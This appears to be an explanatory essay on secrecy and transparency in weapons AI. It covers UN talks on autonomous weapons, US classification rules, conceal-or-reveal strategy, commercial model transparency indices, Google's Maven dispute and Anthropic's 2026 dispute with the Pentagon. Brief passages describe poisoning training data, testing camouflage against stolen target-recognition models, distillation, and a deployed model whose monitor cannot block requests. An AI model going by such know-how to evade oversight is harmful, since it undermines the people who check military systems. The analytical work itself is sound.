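# Secrecy in Military and Commercial AI Research and the Prospects for Developing Weapons AI Openly and Jointly

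## What does transparency mean for AI in weapons, and who would see what?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from recruitment and equipment maintenance to surveillance and the choice of targets. Weapons AI, the part closest to the use of force, is AI that is built into a weapon or that people use to find, choose or attack targets. States guard their research on it closely, and the companies that supply much of the technology also keep secrets. Diplomats, officers and campaigners call for more transparency, but they often want different things. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) found that some governments take transparency to mean that states should disclose something about how their systems work and how they test them. Others mean only that their own commanders should understand the equipment.

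### A weapon that picks its target, and software that proposes one

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. The drone searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off the attack. People compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody chose the particular radar that the drone hits. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

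The Maven Smart System, which US forces use, helps frontline operators identify and strike military targets, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper. It is weapons AI, although it is not itself a weapon. Software of this kind proposes a target, and if an officer approves it, the target goes to the crew of a weapon, which may or may not be autonomous. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") is similar. Investigative reporters cited by cep found that it recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives, at a volume no human analysts could match. Israel denies using AI to select targets without human involvement, but has released little about how its systems work.

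An outsider worried about the Harpy would want to know what is in its library, how close a match has to be, and how large an area the drone may search. With Maven or Habsora, it would be more useful to know how people use the system, including how long an officer spends on each proposal and how often anyone rejects one. Technical files would not contain this information.

### Why states dispute the definition

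International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, where a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. The group has spent much of its time debating single words. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the dispute over "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping and most states wanted to remove. Those opposed to the word argued that lethality results from how someone uses a weapon and is not a property of the weapon, and that the word could open a loophole for systems that only injure people or destroy objects.

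The word "identify" caused as much trouble. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target by themselves. They warned that without "identify" the talks would extend to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra verb could only narrow the definition. The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December in its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The practical worry is that a state could give a person a nominal part in identifying targets and then say that its weapon falls outside the rules.

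A third dispute, over how much human choice takes a weapon out of the definition, ran into the last days of the group's mandate in September 2026. Hardly anyone wanted to include every "fire-and-forget" missile, which guides itself to a target that a person has chosen. But Ireland objected, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, that an operator's judgement about a group of targets becomes more out of date the longer and farther a weapon travels. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair then stated for the record that the exclusion applies if personnel have themselves picked out a particular formation, but not if they have named only a category and the machine finds the members. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

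The group adopted its report, including this characterization, by consensus. States avoid calling it a definition, and in November they gave themselves two more years to suggest rules that may or may not be binding, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

Bruun and colleagues trace the disagreement over the wording to states' interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out. By contrast, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, urged states not to narrow the scope of the wording. This matters for transparency because a duty to report on autonomous weapons would cover only the weapons that fit the definition.

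Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, doubt that a yes-or-no test can work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they describe autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people use it. Since the 1980s, the US Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Horowitz and Kahn also attribute part of the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to the difference between the company's phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems".

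They are probably right about the engineering, but a legal duty still needs a threshold. Sari offers a way to partly satisfy both concerns. No weapon performs all of target selection, since people always choose the categories, build the profiles and set the confidence level in advance. The useful question is which of these tasks humans complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. A state could answer that for most weapons without disclosing any code.

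### Insiders, outsiders and the black box

Marijan's central distinction is between internal and external transparency. Internal transparency is openness within a military, towards the operators who use a system, the commanders who answer for it and the reviewers who approve it. External transparency is openness towards outsiders, such as parliaments, the public, allies or rivals. Governments find the internal kind much easier to promise. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed by the time Marijan wrote, commits them to methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". A state could fully honour that commitment without disclosing anything to outsiders.

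Engineers also use "transparency" to mean that people can explain how a model arrived at its output. Often nobody can do this for deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, which is why they are called "black boxes". One remedy is to fit a simpler "surrogate model", such as a short decision tree that a person can read, to the network's predictions. The tree approximates what the network does but may miss what goes on inside it, and some scholars whom Marijan cites dismiss the result as "ersatz understanding".

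Secrecy and inexplicability are different problems, though they are easily confused because both keep outsiders from understanding a system. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* separates three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the way a model computes and the way people reason. Military systems probably suffer from all three, and each needs a different remedy. A government can choose to end concealment, and training can reduce illiteracy, but the mismatch would remain even if every file were published. For example, a specialist with access could read through the Harpy's list of radar signatures and spot an error. The SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon in Sari's account, instead matches camera images against features it has learned for each type of target. Learned features are much harder to check by reading, so the specialist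 would have to rely on tests.

The philosopher Nathan Wood, whom Marijan discusses, thinks soldiers need little explanation of an AI system as long as they know when it will work and when it won't. An Israeli colonel similarly reported being sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", that is, with following the critical steps without knowing what each artificial neuron does. This seems right for soldiers using a system, but predicting when it will work depends on conditions staying close to those of the tests. A reconnaissance system that worked well in Ukraine may behave differently in a desert, or against an enemy who tries to confuse it. Also, as Marijan points out, investigators of a suspected war crime must establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person chose wrongly, which requires at least some explanation.

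States have been reluctant to put any of this in writing. The June 2026 draft of the UN text required the critical functions of an autonomous weapon to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version contains none of the four terms, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The chair's summary to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* instead contains a looser requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

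### One drone programme, four audiences

Suppose a state builds a drone that searches a set area for enemy armoured vehicles and attacks the ones it recognises, using an image-recognition model that a private firm trained.

The drone's operators need the most practical knowledge. They should see in real time what it is doing, know what weather, terrain and types of vehicle the developers' tests covered, know where it tends to fail, and be able to call it off. Marijan would add training in how a display can influence its user's conclusions. Source code would be of little use to them. The military's lawyers and auditors need more of the paperwork, including records of where the training images came from and how the tests went, for the weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon may lawfully be used.

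Parliament and the public could learn that the programme exists, what it costs, what classes of target the drone may attack, what control a human keeps, and whether the weapons review is complete. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for governments to be much more open about such matters, while accepting that sensitive operational information needs protection. Hostile intelligence services can read whatever a government publishes, so the public can learn only what the state would be willing to tell an enemy. A parliamentary committee that sits in private could also see failed tests and incident reports, though voters would have to trust its members.

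Allies who will fight beside the drone have a strong reason to ask how well it tells their vehicles from the enemy's, and under what conditions it fails to. The state could give them test results and let their officers watch trials, but Marijan finds it unclear whether states are willing to share even among allies. The December 2025 UN draft only encouraged a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and to commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

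A rival state would see the least. In 2015, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested that states tell one another about their procedures for deploying such weapons and about the degree and type of human control in each. For this drone, a state might disclose that a commander must approve every search area and that flights have a fixed time limit. Sharing the model's recognition scores would trade security for transparency, because a rival that learned which camouflage defeats the model would also learn how to hide its tanks. Turkey sought to limit disclosure in September 2026, when its delegate stated for the record that nothing in the UN report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

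The private firm in the example matters because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in traffic footage is a fair starting point for one that recognises them on a battlefield. Ukraine has relied on commercial off-the-shelf tools, and Marijan warns that such products may not have been adequately tested for war. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports from five regional consultations held in 2025 that industry shapes military systems through its design choices, data practices, testing and maintenance. Participants also feared that AI capabilities would spread to non-state armed groups. Some of what an inspector or an ally would want to see therefore belongs to a company, and a rival may already be able to buy some of what it needs. But Horowitz and Kahn note that AI running on board a weapon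 has to be narrow and well bounded, and they see no clear use there yet for large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. These models are better suited to targeting software, and cep names Maven as the most visible example of their use by the United States.

### From disclosure to joint development

Openness also varies in depth. The shallowest form is disclosure, in which a state releases what it chooses and outsiders take its word. States already do this with arms transfers, though inconsistently. The owner of the drone might publish only its policy on human control.

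Confidence-building measures go further because they involve other states directly. Measures such as notifications, visits and exchanges of data reduce mistrust but do not prove that anyone has kept a promise. Some nuclear powers have told one another how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they hold. For the drone, a state might announce large trials in advance or invite foreign officers to watch one. Marijan puts most of her hope for external transparency in these measures, partly because she does not expect outside bodies to evaluate or certify military AI in the near term.

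Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party keeps a commitment, so the commitment must be precise enough to test. Inspectors might be able to test "a human approves every search area" if they could see mission logs and had reason to trust them, but "we use AI responsibly" is too vague to test.

In joint development, two or more states build a system together and share data, designs, tests or staff. Each partner learns things about the system that an inspector would be unlikely to see. Usually only a small group has this knowledge, and two allies could build the drone together while telling their own parliaments almost nothing. Verification is still necessary, because a partner may know every component of the shared drone and have no idea what the other state is building alone.

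## Why do armed forces keep their AI research secret?

Armed forces keep AI research secret mainly to stop an enemy from copying a system or learning how to defeat it. They also keep a good deal secret out of habit, because an official takes less risk by classifying a document than by releasing it. Documents classified for either reason carry the same markings, so outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies.

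### The legal machinery

Democracies tend to disclose more about defence than authoritarian states do, as Marijan notes, and the United States has published many of its rules on secrecy. American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they think disclosure would do. Reading it requires a security clearance, which about 4.2 million Americans held in 2019, 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level (Hathaway 2021). A separate statute covers nuclear information. Executive orders govern almost all other classified information, and any president can rewrite them, as a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pointed out in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997).

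A special access programme adds another barrier. Even people with the highest clearance learn nothing about it until its managers "read in" each of them. Such a programme restricts access to most information about the B-21, the new US heavy bomber.

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a design to a foreigner can require a licence. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials impose a secrecy order on a patent application if they judge that publishing it would harm national security, even when a private inventor did the work without public money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes some orders that forbid only export and others that ban all disclosure and require secure storage. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect, up from 5,792 six years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (2018)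 noted that the government had not released the criteria it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI research these orders cover.

One important US rule limits secrecy in research. In the early 1980s the government used export controls and a nuclear law to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of scientific conferences that foreigners attended, as Physics Today reported. Professional societies protested, and in September 1985 President Reagan responded with a directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research, design and production. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that sees a danger in a project it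 funds must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. It may not otherwise restrict unclassified research unless a statute provides for the restriction. The directive cites a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that universities and open publication had contributed little to the technology the Soviet Union obtained.

Under this rule, a university team can publish a new method for recognising vehicles in photographs. Secrecy usually begins later, when engineers train a model on images of enemy armour and build it into a drone.

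Congress has since used the exception for statutes. Recent defence laws bar Pentagon funding for universities that do even fundamental research with foreign institutions on a government list, according to the AAU, an association of American research universities. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) likewise calls for banning fundamental-research funding to listed Chinese military companies. These measures restrict who may take part in the research but leave its findings open.

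### What an enemy could do with the details

Some military advantages, unlike a new tank, disappear once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these "clandestine capabilities". In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. Its leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by building quieter boats. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover part of its advantage.

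A target-recognition model has the same weakness. An enemy who knows which features the model relies on can improve its camouflage and build decoys that display those features. Marijan adds that details of how a system works could help someone interfere with its operation or poison its training data by planting false examples in it.

Software is also unusually easy to steal. Spies who obtain the drawings of a missile still need a factory, materials and skilled workers. A trained model is a file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. They can also test disguises against the copy until one fools it, and the owner would have no way of noticing. Companies guard their models against theft too, though mostly for commercial reasons.

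The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science, set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. The group concluded that classification is most useful near the "blueprint" stage, when the work consists of detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and that classifying basic research achieves little. In AI, the nearest thing to a blueprint is probably the trained model together with its data and test results. The methods behind it are often already public.

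Test results are sensitive because they show where a system fails. The task force thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in weapons already in service, particularly until engineers have fixed them. It also warned that the restriction must not keep people from recognising the problem or repairing it. Neural networks make this harder, since even their developers may not know all the ways a model can fail. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this opacity, combined with AI's military importance, makes states more secretive. Each side then finds it harder to judge what its rivals can do and what they intend.

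Officials also have personal reasons to keep information secret. Goitein (2023), a specialist on government secrecy, told the US Senate that officials who fail to protect information face harsh penalties, while no one has ever faced serious consequences for classifying it wrongly. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits to having disciplined service members who mishandled documents, even inadvertently, but never one who overclassified them. The names of Baghdad's routes were technically classified, although they hung on the wall of nearly every operations centre. Incentives like these probably account for some of the secrecy around military AI, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

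### Conceal or reveal

A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer a nuclear attack by destroying all life on earth, but has not yet announced it. Announcing a weapon may not be enough, because the rival may think the announcement is a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also show the rival how to respond.

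Green and Long propose that officials should conceal a capability if it would be hard to replace and the adversary could easily counter it. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command systems, whose weak points the Soviets could have repaired fairly easily. Officials can reveal a capability if it has substitutes and the adversary is likely to respond slowly. For example, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have needed an expensive overhaul to stop this one.

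Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that long peacetime competition gives states more reason to reveal secret military capabilities, because they want political benefits from their weapons even if no war comes. Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to do so.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure, suggesting that the owner of an anti-ship missile, for example, might publish its range and accuracy but withhold the technical data.

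By these tests, a state should conceal most details of a target-recognition model. A countermeasure may be as cheap as paint or netting, and it could work against every weapon that runs the model. The result of the uniqueness test is less clear, because developers can retrain a model much faster than a navy can replace its sonar. But they must first notice that the enemy has adapted and collect images of the new disguise. Until they retrain the model, the weapon would not work properly. The state could still announce that its drones can find vehicles under trees, and perhaps show this in a trial, without disclosing the conditions in which they fail.

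A large drone fleet is better suited to display. Its strength comes partly from numbers, which are hard to hide, and an enemy who learns the number still has to buy enough defences. According to the White House strategy, large numbers of cheap drones, combined with advanced strike weapons, can also push rivals into spending more on expensive air and missile defences. Rivals will spend that money only if they know about the drones. Revealing the software is riskier, because thousands of aircraft that share one model also share its faults. The sensible policy is therefore to show the aircraft and hide the code, the radio links and the test failures.

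The United States recently made a similar choice about weapons in space. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the country has weapons in orbit, which no official had previously acknowledged. A Space Force spokesperson told reporters that "Open communication strengthens deterrence", according to ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026). But Meink would not say what the weapons can do, Smith reported in *Meink* (2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Smith that China and Russia might use the statement to justify their own offensive programmes. Green and Long's two questions cover neither that risk nor the danger, raised by Allison, Herzog and colleagues in *Correspondence* (2020), a reply to the article, that others will acquire the technology once they hear about it.

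### How outsiders find things out

Much of what the public knows about weapons AI comes from reporters, leaked papers and purchasing notices. Press investigations made Israel's targeting systems, such as Habsora, a public issue, and Marijan notes that Israel's denial has not satisfied critics. Outsiders cannot check either the reports or the denial without access to records of how officers used the software.

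China's forces are harder to study. China and Russia already disclose some capabilities selectively, as the Washington think tank CSBA observes, so foreigners see mainly what those governments want them to see. Holmes cites China's guided-missile destroyers, which look much like American ones. Analysts cannot tell from photographs whether the sensors and computers inside are as good. AI adds to this difficulty because it may not change a weapon's appearance at all.

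Foreign researchers also read the Chinese military's procurement notices. A buyer has to tell possible suppliers what it wants, so these notices can reveal a lot. But they show what the military hopes to buy, which may differ from what it receives or what works in the field. Secret purchases would not appear in the public record, so counting the notices could give a misleading picture of the whole programme.

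In the United States, leaks add detail to what the government announces. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Two months later a reporter obtained a one-page internal memo about it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027 and begin the command's initial operations by October 1. The memo's two signatories also wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Without the leak, the public would probably not have seen that sentence, which matters for congressional oversight. The published details concern dates, careers and legal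 powers, and leave open how far the command's drones would choose their own targets.

Leaks are also a poor substitute for disclosure because the leaker chooses what to release. The Moynihan Commission found that loyal American officials almost routinely leaked classified information to win policy disputes, which gave an advantage to "the least scrupulous players".

### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

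The 1970 task force included Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, so it was not hostile to weapons research. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. It also thought the Pentagon could classify as much as 90 percent less technical information and would then protect the rest better. Some members favoured complete openness, but the group agreed that the country would not accept it.

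The task force mainly argued that secrecy slows down the country that imposes it. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and work on civilian nuclear reactors accelerated after a similar decision in the mid-1950s. American and Soviet secrecy did not delay Britain or China for long in building hydrogen bombs. These examples are suggestive, but the task force picked them, and electronics would surely have advanced after the war anyway. The figures of five years and 90 percent are expert judgements, not measurements.

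The task force's point about people seems stronger, and it applies well to AI. Special access rules limit how many competent specialists can examine a problem. The task force looked closely at one restricted programme and concluded that it should never have been restricted. It also found that laboratories doing highly classified work had growing trouble recruiting the best scientists. Private companies now lead much of AI research, as Romansky notes, so many of the people who could find a fault in a military model work outside the armed forces. In its strategy, the White House accepts part of this argument and promises to roll back overclassification that keeps experts from contributing.

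Secrecy can also keep a weapon from the people who are meant to use it. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly in war if its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Even in classified war games, many players lack access to the secret programmes. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called the hidden capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players must trust that they exist and will work. This would be especially risky with weapons AI, since commanders need to know when a model is likely to fail. Strict limits on access can therefore undermine the internal transparency that governments say they support.

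The harm to oversight is harder to measure. The Moynihan Commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It estimated that officials made 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them Top Secret. It proposed a law that would require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure and to leave information unclassified in cases of significant doubt. Secrets would normally expire after ten years. The commission observed that earlier reports had achieved little. Almost twenty years later, Blanton (2016), who directed the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been put into practice.

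In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information, as Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In his memo, Feinberg blamed existing procedures for "dysfunction" that produces incorrect classifications, slows innovation and keeps other units from using data. The Air Force had earlier described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in a notice to industry. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions.

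Defence ministries rarely concede so much, and the admission supports what critics have been saying since 1970. The remedy is less certain. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and help information reach allies sooner, but could also spread mistakes faster. An adversary might also piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. Faster software would not change the penalties that make officials cautious, and if the system learns from their past decisions, it may learn to overclassify as well.

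## Why do AI companies keep research secret, and what changes when they work for armed forces?

AI companies keep research secret mainly to stop competitors from copying it, whereas armed forces worry more that an enemy will learn how to defeat a weapon. A company that sells to the armed forces is subject to both kinds of secrecy. It may also no longer know what happens to its own model.

### What a company loses by publishing

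A leading AI model costs far more to train than to copy. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has put the cost of training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at more than $100 million. Training produces the model's "weights", the file of numbers that a thief would want to steal. Most leading American companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Even then, a competitor can ask the model many questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation.

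Methods are harder to guard because employees take them to their next job. Patents help little, since a patent application eventually publishes the invention and a company could rarely prove that a competitor had used its training method. Trade secret law works better for AI companies. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, and the protection has no time limit as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to maintain that secrecy. A company that publishes its method loses this protection for good.

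Companies also worry about lawsuits, especially over training data. They have trained models on books, articles and images without permission, and publishing a list of sources would give copyright owners evidence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Publishing test results carries a similar risk, because a company that has described a fault in its model cannot later claim it was unaware of the fault.

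Companies also give safety as a reason. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Sometimes the danger is clear, as when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026. More often, an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more.

### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured this secrecy since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The index scores each developer on 100 points, which range from how the company builds its model to how people use it. The first edition covered ten companies, and the best scores ran from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

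The average score then rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team had revised its questions and added companies it had not scored before, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people start using the model.

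The scoring depends partly on the companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their main models, and that the Index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A high score also shows only that a company has published something on a point, not that the information is correct.

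Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on incentives across the industry. Customers may also have some influence. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. The group is small, and IBM's score must account for some of the gap, but business customers can insist on knowing what they are buying. A defence ministry could do the same, but it would have no reason to share the answers with the public.

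The Index covers commercial products such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, but not the versions that companies build for governments. The public knows much less about those versions.

### What military work adds

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for important national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). It announced the awards publicly, but The Intercept had to sue for records of how the four companies and the military work together. The Intercept published its findings more than a year later (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

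The best public account of how a commercial model works inside a classified network is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of a lawsuit. Anthropic trains a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and delivers it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model without Anthropic's supervision before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot open, change or shut down the model, and it cannot see what users ask. Software on the network scores each request for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic does not receive the scores. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it.

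So the people who know the model best learn of its failures only if officials choose to tell them. If Claude Gov regularly misread a certain kind of intelligence report, an analyst might notice, but the engineers who could correct the fault in the next version might never hear of it. The Pentagon can test the model as much as it likes but did not train it, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, complained of having to operate a "black box". The secrecy that protects operations thus weakens internal transparency on both sides of the contract.

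Military work also restricts what staff may say. Employees with a security clearance must protect classified information for life, so they cannot discuss it with uncleared colleagues. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. They also fear that classification rules will limit what university laboratories can publish. In the United States, the 1985 directive on fundamental research gives universities some protection from such rules, but it does not cover a company's product development.

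European law leaves much the same gap. The EU's AI Act makes developers document their systems and disclose some facts about them, but it excludes defence, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The exemption covers systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it applies to private firms as well as armies. A system that also has civilian customers remains subject to the Act for its civilian uses. The firm that trained the drone's recognition model in the earlier example might therefore have to document a version it sold for traffic control, but not the version that finds tanks. EU governments wanted the exemption because national security is their own responsibility under the EU treaties. They could write equivalent rules for themselves, but the Act does not require them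 to.

### Google and Project Maven

The first large public dispute over such work began in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google was supplying some of the AI. Most Google employees learned of this only when colleagues raised it internally and the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March. More than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and stay out of "the business of war". Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use.

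Leaked emails made the dispute worse. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but the emails mentioned at least $15 million and hopes of much more. In one of them, a senior Google scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI at all when they announced the deal. The company was rightly worried about its reputation, rather than about trade secrets or enemy countermeasures. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

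The protest changed what Google did for some years, but it did not stop Maven. Other companies took over, and the programme grew into the targeting system that US forces use today. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025 and won its share of the new Pentagon awards five months later. Staff can hold a company to account only if they know what it is doing. Google's staff found out about Maven because the work was not too secret to discuss in the office. They would have been much less likely to find out if it had been done on a classified network.

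### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute was about the terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic's policy for these agencies allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

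On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. The formal notice arrived on March 4, after Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about a new draft of the contract and written "I think we are very close here."

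Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and that one of its executives resigned in protest. OpenAI's head of national security defended the deal by arguing that the company's models would run only in the cloud, while a weapon that acts by itself needs a model on board. Keeping models in the cloud is a stronger safeguard than a contract clause, because nobody can fit a model into a drone without having the weights. But it does little to restrict software that proposes targets to officers, since that software can run in the cloud. According to press reports that Hiebert cites, Claude was already doing such work, and within hours of the ban American forces were using it through the Maven system for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran.

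#### The two court cases

The government had excluded Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue twice, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by adversaries. Michael's four-page memo had warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude, but by the time of the ruling the government had largely abandoned that argument. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

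The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on September 25. It voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, passed in 2018, and held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, after weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

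On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three similar rulings since 2018. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite the victory in California.

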